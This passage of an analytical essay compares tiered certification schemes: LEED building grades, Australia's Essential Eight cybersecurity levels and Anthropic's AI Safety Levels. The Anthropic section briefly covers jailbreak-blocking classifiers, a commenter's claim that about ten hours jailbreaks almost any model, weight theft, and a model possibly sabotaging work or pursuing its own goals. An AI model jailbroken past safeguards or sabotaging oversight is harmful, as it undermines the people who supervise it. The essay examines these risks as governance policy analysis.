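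A builder can also reach a higher tier by exaggerating a building's features. Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan (2020), in *In the LEED*, describe two identical buildings with features worth 32 points, one of which gets Silver because its builder exaggerates a single feature. Early versions of LEED made this possible because they had no on-site audits and awarded energy points by comparing the design with a modeled standard building. Flowers and colleagues treat the excess of buildings at the thresholds as a measure of exaggeration and estimate it at about 10 percent of 4,486 buildings. Six years earlier, Matisoff and Noonan had interpreted the same kind of excess as real improvement, and scores alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

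### The move to higher grades

The distribution of grades changed a great deal over time, as the figures from Flowers and colleagues for buildings under the version 2 rules show:

| Year of certification | Buildings | Certified | Silver | Gold | Platinum | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 56 | 42.9% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 1.8% | 33.1 |
| 2008 | 322 | 27.6% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 6.2% | 36.2 |
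| 2012 | 440 | 18.0% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 6.4% | 37.3 |
| 2016 | 229 | 7.9% | 36.7% | 45.4% | 10.0% | 39.0 |

This is strong evidence against the idea that a low tier inevitably becomes the norm. Flowers and colleagues call it a race to the top, partly because bunching also declined. Their measure of exaggeration fell from 20 percent for buildings certified up to 2004 to just under 10 percent when they included buildings up to 2010, and it changed little after that.

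The decline in bunching is less convincing than the rise in grades. The early figure rests on 101 buildings, and Flowers and colleagues acknowledge that later builders may simply have left larger safety margins. Grades may have risen because builders gained experience and green technology became easier to obtain while the thresholds stayed the same. That probably made Gold easier to reach in 2016 than in 2004. Each building also appears only once, so the figures show that later projects aimed higher, not that the same owners moved up.

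The council has tightened the rules in later versions, but the changes affect only new buildings. An existing building keeps its grade even if it would not qualify for that grade under the new rules.

Competition can lead builders to choose lower grades. Rysman and colleagues studied 6,834 commercial buildings and found, after adjusting for differences between local markets, that builders tended to choose a lower grade where earlier buildings in the area had high ones, and a higher grade where earlier buildings had low ones. If only a few tenants will pay extra for Platinum, a builder gains less from putting up the second or third Platinum building in town. This tendency to differ from earlier buildings accounted for 16.5 percent of the variation in grades that observable factors explained.

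### Whether graded buildings save energy

Energy bills can help check whether a LEED grade reflects how a building is run, though energy is only one of the things LEED rewards. *Energy and Greenhouse Gas Savings for LEED-Certified US Office Buildings* (Scofield, Brodnitz and Cornell, 2021) compared about 550 LEED offices with about 3,600 other offices in the same ten cities. The LEED offices used 7 percent less source energy, a measure that includes losses in generating and delivering electricity. Compared with newer offices only, they used 10 percent less.

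The savings did not increase steadily with the grade. Only Gold offices had statistically significant savings, and Platinum offices saved no more than Gold ones. The points that a new building had earned for energy explained less than 1 percent of the variation in actual savings between buildings.

Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. Clay, Severnini and Sun, in *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, compared LEED-certified renovated federal buildings with similar uncertified ones and found no significant energy savings on average. Buildings with higher energy scores did become more efficient in their sample. The average savings were small partly because owners could earn points in other areas instead of saving energy, and partly because federal buildings without LEED were improving too.

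The most favorable result comes from Los Angeles. The US Energy Information Administration describes a study of electricity data from more than 175,000 commercial buildings there. The study matched participants in three efficiency programs, including LEED, with similar buildings outside them. Participants saved 18 to 30 percent, depending on the program. Scofield and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant electricity savings among LEED offices but large savings in other fuels. The two studies covered different places and used different comparison groups, and neither assigned buildings to LEED at random.

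Some evidence also suggests that reaching a higher grade involves useful work. Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan (2018), in *For what it's worth*, found that builders who upgraded to the highest grades were more likely to choose features that benefited the owner. Owners seemed willing to wait longer for an energy investment to pay off if it also brought a better label. Overall, a LEED grade seems to be weak evidence of lower energy use, and a higher grade is not reliably stronger evidence.

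### Why a certifier might offer only a few grades

If builders respond so strongly to the thresholds, the council could encourage effort between them by adding more thresholds or advertising exact scores. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen showed that exact scores can keep middling organizations from applying.

In their model, the most informative scheme is either a single pass mark or a pass mark with exact scores for the very best applicants. Several grades can make sense when the audience already expects different things from different applicants. A Silver rating may be worth the cost to a firm with a poor reputation but not to one that people already think is good.

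Existing labels mostly fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five with exact scores or more than a few levels. All five mandatory labels in their data used fine or exact grades. A government that can compel firms to take part doesn't need to attract them with a flattering category.

The model cannot show whether grades improve quality, because it treats quality as fixed. It also assumes that the certifier measures quality perfectly, and the energy results cast doubt on that for LEED. Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite another model, by Dubey and Geanakoplos, in which letter grades can get the most effort out of students who care about their rank. Those students compete for a limited number of good grades, whereas LEED doesn't limit how many buildings can earn a high grade.

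Fischer and Lyon's model lets firms choose their quality, but its argument for several tiers in a market with many high-cost firms assumes that no other label competes with the sponsor's.

Rysman and colleagues simulated a LEED scheme with two grades instead of four. Some builders raised their scores to reach the higher grade, but total investment fell. Builders tend to earn only the minimum for their grade, so removing a threshold removes their reason to reach it. A former Platinum builder, for example, could drop back to the Gold minimum. The best place for the upper threshold was between the old Silver and Gold thresholds. Setting it at Platinum affected too few buildings, and setting it at Silver let too many builders stop short of Gold.

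The simulation supports having more tiers, but it covers only buildings that earned a certificate. It therefore leaves out owners' decisions about whether to participate, which are central to both theories.

### Applying the LEED evidence to safety levels

Where a tier's threshold is set probably matters as much for safety as for buildings. A tier that almost nobody can reach, like SLSA's old Level 4, will change little, and one that almost everybody has passed gives organizations no reason to improve further. If a safety scheme has a large gap between two tiers, organizations may cluster at the lower threshold, as builders did between 39 and 51 points.

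Grading by total points is harder to justify in security than in construction. A builder can make up for ordinary insulation with a better site, and the building may still be greener overall. But good backups don't keep out an attacker who finds a weak password. CMM and SLSA levels avoid this problem by requiring an organization or a build to meet every requirement of a level.

That design also makes bunching hard to measure. Few safety schemes publish scores, so the organizations concentrated at CMMI Level 3 could include some that barely passed and others that had done most of the work for Level 4. Assessors could record how many of the next tier's requirements each organization already meets, and the scheme's owner could publish the totals without names. Researchers could then see how many organizations had met only their tier's minimum, and organizations would keep the benefit of a broad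 grade.

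## Raising the required level: Australia's Essential Eight

The Essential Eight is a set of eight cybersecurity measures that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, first published in 2017. The Australian government made Level 2 mandatory for its departments in 2022, and the directorate made that level much stricter in 2023. The government publishes results for each measure, so outsiders can see how many departments reach a level and where the others fall short.

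The yearly figures come from three Australian Signals Directorate reports, *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023), *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) and *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025). All three rely on a survey in which government bodies describe their own security.

### Eight measures and the weakest-measure rule

Two of the measures are installing security updates for applications and for operating systems. Two more control access by using multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and by limiting administrator accounts. Application control lets only approved programs run, and user application hardening turns off risky features in everyday software. The last two are restricting macros (small programs inside Microsoft Office files) and making regular backups.

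Each measure has a maturity level from 0 to 3, with higher levels meant to stop more skilled attackers. Level 0 means there are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The directorate had dropped level 0 but later restored it to give assessors a broader range of ratings, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*.

An organization's overall level is that of its weakest measure. If seven measures are at Level 2 and backups are at Level 1, the organization is at Level 1 overall. It would stay there even if it raised the other seven to Level 3, until it raised backups to Level 2. SLSA moved in the opposite direction when it split into tracks.

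The rule suits measures that are meant to make up for one another's weaknesses, since an attacker needs only one gap. It also pushes spending toward the weakest measure, even when spending the same money elsewhere would reduce risk more.

An organization that cannot fully implement a measure may use a compensating control, a different safeguard that gives equivalent protection. Under the model, appropriate exceptions do not prevent an organization from meeting a level (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025).

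### How Level 2 became mandatory

Four of the eight measures have been compulsory since April 2013, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The rule applies to "noncorporate Commonwealth entities," mainly departments and agencies that are legally part of the government. Government-owned companies and other legally separate bodies are only encouraged to follow it.

The old standard was demanding on paper. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* reported that auditors treated the required rating as equivalent to Level 3 on the four measures. A 2021 audit report, quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2021), shows that the directorate at the time recommended Level 3 as a baseline for all eight.

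On July 1, 2022, the government changed the requirement to Level 2 on all eight measures. Departments must also consider whether the threats they face warrant Level 3. The new requirement set a lower level but covered twice as many measures, so it is hard to say whether it was stricter overall.

The directorate then tightened Level 2 twice without renaming it. In November 2022, it began to require automated searches for devices on the network at least every two weeks and up-to-date databases for finding vulnerabilities. A much larger revision in November 2023 affected most of the eight measures. Because the survey repeats every year, the new requirements soon applied to everyone, whereas a CMMI rating can last for three years.

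### Results since 2022

| Survey year | Level 2 or higher overall | Entities that responded | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19% | 92% of all entities | Last survey before the mandate |
| 2023 | 25% | About 164 of 189 | The mandate and a small tightening |
| 2024 | 15% | 179 of 190 | A large tightening |
| 2025 | 22% | 180 of 194 | No change to the model |

The share rose by 6 percentage points in the first year of the mandate, although Level 2 had become slightly harder to reach. The mandate may have helped, but several measures had already improved the year before.

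A better test would compare the entities under the mandate with the rest, but the published figures combine the two groups. In 2025, 101 of the 180 respondents were under the mandate, and about 40 of the 180 had reached Level 2. Even if all of those 40 were under the mandate, roughly 60 percent of the entities required to reach Level 2 had not done so after three years.

Software suppliers could lose contracts if they missed the CMMI level that buyers asked for, but a department below Level 2 can still do well in the government's wider review of protective security. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that 92 percent of entities were rated "Effective" overall in that review. The review and the survey use different methods, but together they imply that about half or more of the departments under the mandate were "Effective" without reaching Level 2.

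### A harder test or worse security?

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of entities at Level 2 fell from 25 to 15 percent. More entities responded in 2024, but this explains little of the drop. If the 15 or so additional respondents had all been below Level 2 and nothing else had changed, the share would have fallen only to about 23 percent.

The results for single measures are more informative. They show the share of entities at Level 2 or higher, counting compensating controls:

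| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 41% | 44% | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Application control | 38% | 52% | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Regular backups | 55% | 55% | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| User application hardening | 23% | 34% | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Limits on administrator accounts | 31% | 35% | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Updates for applications | 33% | 42% | 44% | 45% | 56% |
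| Updates for operating systems | 40% | 47% | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Restrictions on Office macros | 31% | 44% | 64% | 68% | 81% |

Three measures rose in 2024, and the largest falls came where the directorate had made major changes. If security had deteriorated generally, most measures should have fallen together.

Multi-factor authentication fell by 31 points. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model changes* (2025) explains that the old rules did not specify which kinds of proof counted, so some organizations relied on biometrics, security questions or "trusted signals." The new rules require something the user has as well as something the user knows, and Level 2 also requires phishing-resistant methods. A department that asked its staff for a password and a security question could therefore lose its level without changing how its staff logged in.

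Application control fell by 21 points after the directorate moved a requirement down from Level 3 to Level 2. Entities now had to use Microsoft's recommended blocklist and review their own rules every year. Backups fell by 11 points. Entities now had to consider how critical all their data was to their work, rather than back up only what they regarded as important.

According to the consultancy IIS Partners, the revision also removed or eased requirements to log macros and update less important devices, while tightening the management of administrator accounts. That fits the rise in macro restrictions and the fall in administrator limits. The slight improvement in both kinds of update fits less well, because the directorate also began asking organizations to deal with critical flaws within 48 hours, as techpartner.news reported in *ASD updates Essential Eight Maturity Model* (2023).

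In 2024, the Australian Signals Directorate said that the new requirements "may account" for the overall decline. A year later, it called them the main reason that results were still below those of 2023. Chris Horlyck, an official at the directorate, confirmed in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* that changing requirements had made agencies' security appear to decline when it had not.

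The harder test probably explains most of the drop. If entities were still improving in the meantime, their results might even have risen under the old rules. To measure the test's effect properly, the directorate would have to score the 2024 answers under the 2023 rules, and it has not published such a comparison. Even so, departments that used security questions were already open to phishing in 2023, when the old test counted them as meeting Level 2.

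The 2025 results are easier to interpret because the model did not change that year. All eight measures improved, and the overall share rose by 7 percentage points. Departments seem to have responded to the stricter requirements as intended, although many were still far from meeting them.

#### What the overall level leaves out

The overall share cannot be higher than the share for the least common measure. In 2023, that measure was limits on administrator accounts, at 40 percent. In 2024, it was multi-factor authentication, at 23 percent, so the overall share would have fallen below 25 percent even if every other measure had been at 100 percent.

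The overall compliance rate can therefore be low even when many entities meet the standard for individual strategies. In 2025, 81 percent of entities met the required standard for restricting macros and 67 percent met it for backups, but only 22 percent met it for all eight strategies.

Success is also concentrated in a small group of entities. If results on the eight measures were unrelated, multiplying the 2025 shares for each measure would put fewer than 1 percent of entities at Level 2 on all eight. The actual share was 22 percent, which suggests that some entities do well on every measure while others struggle with several. The published figures do not distinguish entities that miss Level 2 on one measure from those that miss it on all eight.

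### What auditors found

The audit office found widespread failure well before the Level 2 mandate. In its audits since 2014, only 24 percent of the entities complied with the four compulsory measures, according to InnovationAus' *Govt fails to meet own cyber standards*. In 2021, the office audited the cyber resilience of three entities, and none passed. One was the Attorney-General's Department, which managed the government's protective security policy at the time.

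In 2020–21, 72 percent of departments acknowledged that they had not fully implemented the cybersecurity policy. HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed* reported that the auditors then checked the self-assessments of 19 entities. Only two claimed the required rating, and both could produce evidence for it. Most of the others rated themselves well below it.

Two confirmed claims are too few to show that self-assessments are generally accurate, but they suggest that false claims were not the main reason for poor results in that group. The directorate's reports do not name departments, to avoid helping attackers choose targets, so departments may have had little reason to exaggerate. Anonymity probably makes it easier to admit a low level, but it also spares a department the embarrassment that might push it to improve.

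Compensating controls are harder to judge from a survey answer. In 2023, 25 percent of entities reached Level 2 if these controls are counted, but only 17 percent did without them, so about a third of the entities that reached the level depended on them. Their quality therefore matters, and a more recent audit found serious problems with them at one department.

In 2026, the auditors examined the Department of Parliamentary Services, which had suffered a high-profile cyber incident in 2019. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that the department used risk-management approaches to cover the gaps in seven of the eight measures, and all seven fell short of what the risk required. Its compensating controls did not cover all its systems. According to techpartner.news' *ANAO finds weaknesses in Department of Parliamentary Services’ cybersecurity posture*, the department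 also had not finished identifying its key systems, which makes it hard to know whether any safeguard covers them all. Cyber Daily reported that the department accepted every recommendation.

Such checks are rare. The directorate carried out only seven of its own maturity assessments in 2024–25, all at high-priority entities. At the state level, iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* reported that the New South Wales cybersecurity office had not yet audited any agency's self-assessment, although it was supposed to start in 2020–21.

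### Why departments miss Level 2

Old technology is the most common obstacle in the surveys. Suppliers no longer issue security updates for some old systems, so departments must replace them or find a substitute safeguard to meet the update requirements. The share of entities that said old systems had affected their work on the Essential Eight rose from 52 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024, then fell to 59 percent in 2025. The 2024 increase may partly reflect the stricter requirements, which some old systems could no longer meet.

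In 2024, the most common reason entities gave for keeping old systems was a failure to prioritize replacement (25 percent), followed by a lack of dedicated funding (24 percent). In 2025, the top two reasons were a lack of funding and the absence of a viable replacement, which together accounted for 64 percent.

Lack of money is also a wider problem. In the government's 2024–25 protective security review, 49 percent of entities listed limits on funding, resources or capability among their top security risks, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. In 2025, 91 percent had work planned to improve their cybersecurity, and 83 percent of those had funded it, or about three-quarters of all entities. A mandate can make a department plan the work, but it doesn't provide the money to replace an unsupported payroll system.

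### Does anyone go on to Level 3?

The directorate combines Levels 2 and 3 in its yearly figures, so they don't show how many entities went further than the mandate requires. At most 22 percent were at Level 3 overall in 2025.

The revision of application control suggests, indirectly, that many entities had stopped at the required level on that measure. The revision moved Microsoft's block list from Level 3 to Level 2 and added an annual review. If most entities at Level 2 had been working toward Level 3, many would already have been using the list, and moving it would have had little effect on their ratings. Instead, the share at Level 2 or higher dropped from 57 to 36 percent. At least a third of those that had met the old Level 2 seem to have lacked the list or the review, though the figures don't show which.

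### Replacing the ladder

In October 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate launched a successor that its *ASD Essentials* describes as an evolution of the Essential Eight. The successor has separate chapters for office IT, cloud services and the systems that run industrial equipment. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that organizations will receive a separate maturity rating for each area of their operations and have more freedom in how they achieve the required outcomes.

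One aim of the new design is to avoid a repeat of 2024. The directorate had been adding defenses against new attacks to the existing levels, so every significant update could make compliance appear to collapse. *ASD evolves Essential Eight, introduces new Essentials series* (Gliddon, 2026) quotes Jayden Cooke, one of the directorate's technical experts, as saying that the new design would allow updates without "creating regulatory impacts." That would make results easier to compare over time. But the regulatory impact also obliged departments to replace weak forms of authentication. If new advice no longer changes what a mandatory level requires, departments will have less reason to follow it promptly.

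The added flexibility also makes compliance harder to check. Prins Ralston, the head of the Australian Computer Society, told Information Age that whether security works is a better question than whether an organization ticked a box, but that someone qualified has to answer it. The government's register lists just over 400 security assessors, who concentrate on public bodies and large companies. For now, the directorate is keeping both frameworks, and existing obligations continue until regulators change them.

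## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of safeguards that get stricter as the company's models get more capable. They come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023 and had revised eight times by July 2026. Anthropic writes the levels it has to meet, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. In Australia, by contrast, one agency writes the Essential Eight and other departments have to meet it.

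### The 2023 design

Anthropic (2023) modeled the levels loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous pathogens. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
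| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, which in 2023 included Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic attackers, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or have low-level autonomous abilities | Security that most non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat, strong measures against misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Not defined | Not defined |

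The security safeguards protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's restrictions. Other safeguards deal with people who try to misuse the model through Anthropic's products.

Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place, until those safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

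To avoid passing a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test its models at least every three months. It would also test whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level.

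Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, so the scale would always extend at least one level beyond its current models. In a footnote, Anthropic said that another company's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom." It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

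### RAND's five security levels

The security measures in the 2023 policy came from a report that the research organization RAND was still preparing. RAND published it in 2024 as *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report grades a developer's security by the strongest attackers the developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or do not single out the developer |
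| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

Anthropic's levels don't correspond exactly to RAND's. ASL-2 security is meant to stop roughly the same attackers as SL2, and the original ASL-3 was close to SL3, with some added protection against states. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the security standard Anthropic had planned for ASL-4.

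### How Anthropic reached ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed the stricter safeguards. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started work on them because it expected that later models might.

Anthropic presented this as a precaution, and it was also close to what the policy required. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was well below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. ISO 26262 similarly requires analysts to choose the higher class when they have a reasonable doubt.

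The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. They block a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that evade the safeguards on many different harmful questions.

Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, which are so large that copying them would take an attacker a long time. In a hypothetical case where the weights took up 2 terabytes and an attacker could move 10 gigabytes a day without raising an alarm, the theft would take 200 days.

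#### Whether the policy made the difference

Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, and believes the policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar frameworks. The most detailed account is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The work depended on many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to respond to customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and cloud companies that offered Claude had to use the same classifiers. The policy made clear to everyone that jailbreak resistance was an official goal,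 and a senior officer was responsible for reaching it.

This is an insider's judgement, and there is no comparable company without a policy to test it against. But Karnofsky's account is more credible because he also describes where the policy failed and isn't sure the classifiers were worth the effort. A commenter on his post doubts that the classifiers achieved much, estimating that about 10 hours of work is enough to jailbreak almost any model. The commenter admits spending only about five hours on the question.

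The move to ASL-3 is still the best evidence that Anthropic's levels can lead to stronger safety practices. The company moved up a level before anyone had proved that it had to, and it built new technology to do so. At first, however, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### Lowering the ASL-3 security standard

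Shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic loosened the level's requirements, mainly those on theft by employees. An earlier version of its policy had already weakened the standard's protection against states.

| Potential thief | September 2023 | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| States | Theft should require significant expense | Covered unless the state specifically targets Anthropic | Same as in March |
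| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | No stated exclusion | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who have access or can request it | No stated exclusion | Covered, except for highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Not covered |

In March 2025, Anthropic promised controls that would reduce "most insider risk." In Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, it promised only to reduce "basic insider risk." The employees best placed to steal the weights were those who could get access to systems that process them, but Anthropic counted all of these employees as "sophisticated" insiders, whatever their skills, and excluded them from the standard.

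Anthropic argued that ASL-3 did not need to cover employees who could steal the model weights. It was concerned that many people would use an unrestricted model to make weapons, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than a theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. Anthropic may be right about the most likely route, but a single employee who posted the weights online could give everyone an unrestricted model. The revision also left the capability thresholds unchanged, so Anthropic lowered the safeguards without finding that the models would be less dangerous.

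Karnofsky describes confusion inside Anthropic about what the security standard meant. Some people thought it covered sophisticated employees with access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic to achieve in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks was achievable but not very ambitious. He thinks Anthropic probably meets this lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic therefore seems to have built more than the final version of ASL-3 required, but that version no longer covered all the insiders that RAND includes in SL3.

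#### Other requirements that changed

In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level before training models at the current one. By then it had described two capability thresholds beyond ASL-3, but when it activated ASL-3 two months later, it had not specified the safeguards for ASL-4.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes such changes. A commenter asks whether Anthropic technically broke its original commitment, since it had only treated Claude Opus 4 as if it might need ASL-3. This precaution made the model safer but also left room for argument about which commitments had taken effect.

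Some revisions followed Anthropic's lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the sixfold safety margin. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the specific margin. Anthropic had sensible reasons, since rushed tests were worse and nobody could measure the margin reliably. But the requirements moved toward what the company was already doing.

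### The incentive not to declare a threshold

When crossing a threshold triggers expensive safeguards, the developer has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Carmakers have a similar reason to rate hazards low, but no one has measured how this affects their ratings. Someone who worked on Anthropic's threshold decisions has described the pressure there.

An example with invented numbers shows why the pressure grows at higher levels. A developer believes there is a 40 percent chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If it treats the model as below the threshold and is wrong, it will lose 20 units in reputation and legal costs, so the expected loss from this choice is 8 units.

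| What the developer must do if the model has crossed | Cost | What the developer prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Add moderately expensive safeguards | 5 | Treat the model as having crossed |
| Pause development for a long time | 100 | Treat the model as below the threshold |
| Publish a report | 1 | Treat the model as having crossed |

With the pause, the developer would prefer to deny the crossing even if it were certain, because 100 is more than 20. With the report, it would acknowledge the crossing at any probability above 5 percent, but a report reduces the danger less than a pause does. The example leaves out any concern the developer has about the harm itself, which would make it more willing to act.

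Anthropic's history is consistent with this. It adopted ASL-3 under uncertainty and later called the cost reasonable. ASL-4 seemed to require protecting the weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought this would mean pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities," but he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

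That is good evidence that the incentive exists, but not that Anthropic has placed models at a lower level than they warranted. Karnofsky was also arguing for removing the requirements that caused the pressure, so he had a reason to emphasize it. An outside team would have to assess the same models independently to show whether the pressure changed any result.

The decisions were becoming less clear-cut. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that crossed it would need ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage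 anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy removed the threshold.

### Why version 3.0 dropped the higher levels

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, kept the ASL-3 safeguards but ended the system of escalating levels. It also removed the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic now recommends SL4 security for the whole industry instead of promising to achieve it alone.

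Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The clearest example was biology, where models passed most of the quick tests, but even a long laboratory trial left it unclear how much they would help someone make a weapon. Second, without clear evidence of danger, Anthropic could not make a strong case for other companies and governments to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

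Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That would have been a clear case of settling, because the company would have moved up the scale without improving its safeguards much. Anthropic removed the levels instead, which was more honest but also ended the requirement to improve its safeguards.

#### From no excuse to a shared condition

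Anthropic now argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the world may become less safe, because the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. This reverses the position in the 2023 footnote, though the change was gradual. In October 2024, Anthropic added a clause that allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 made competitors' actions central to the policy.

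### Karnofsky's defense and GovAI's verdict

Karnofsky argues that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was both, so people worked hard on it. The security goals for ASL-4 were so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on unlikely solutions or make small improvements and hope they would not need to meet the standard soon. He also thinks the focus on protecting weights may have drawn attention away from more ordinary security work.

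In his view, a pause by Anthropic alone would probably not persuade anyone. Nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, so a pause would look like a false alarm, and some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances but does not believe anyone can specify them reliably in advance.

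His argument that unreachable goals motivate people poorly is persuasive, and it fits what happened to SLSA's old Level 4. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so much. Karnofsky calls the commitments to pause "implied," although the 2023 policy stated in bold type that following the levels meant committing to pause. A commenter on his post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. He had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

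Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. However, they had always thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They point out that the update did not lower any safeguard already in place.

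One new commitment could still improve Anthropic's safety practices. The company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could match it at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top." Similar competition led Indian software exporters to follow their rivals to CMM Level 3.

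The commitment has limits, though. Companies keep many security measures secret, so strong evidence may be rare, and Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up. The commitment also depends on another developer improving first, because if every developer promised only to match the others, they could all keep that promise without improving.

### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It sets out what Anthropic plans to do alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do:

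| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Safeguards that stop well-resourced groups, probably with security around SL4 |
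| Could sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the AI will not do this |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Security research, detailed logs of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | Security around SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

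For most of these dangers, Anthropic promises less than it thinks the world needs. The last recommendation also covers the employees it excluded from ASL-3 in 2025. Anthropic expects to meet some of the recommendations, including those for known weapons, but says it can't guarantee this.

If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. If all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Both commitments depend on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it often won't have. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

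#### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

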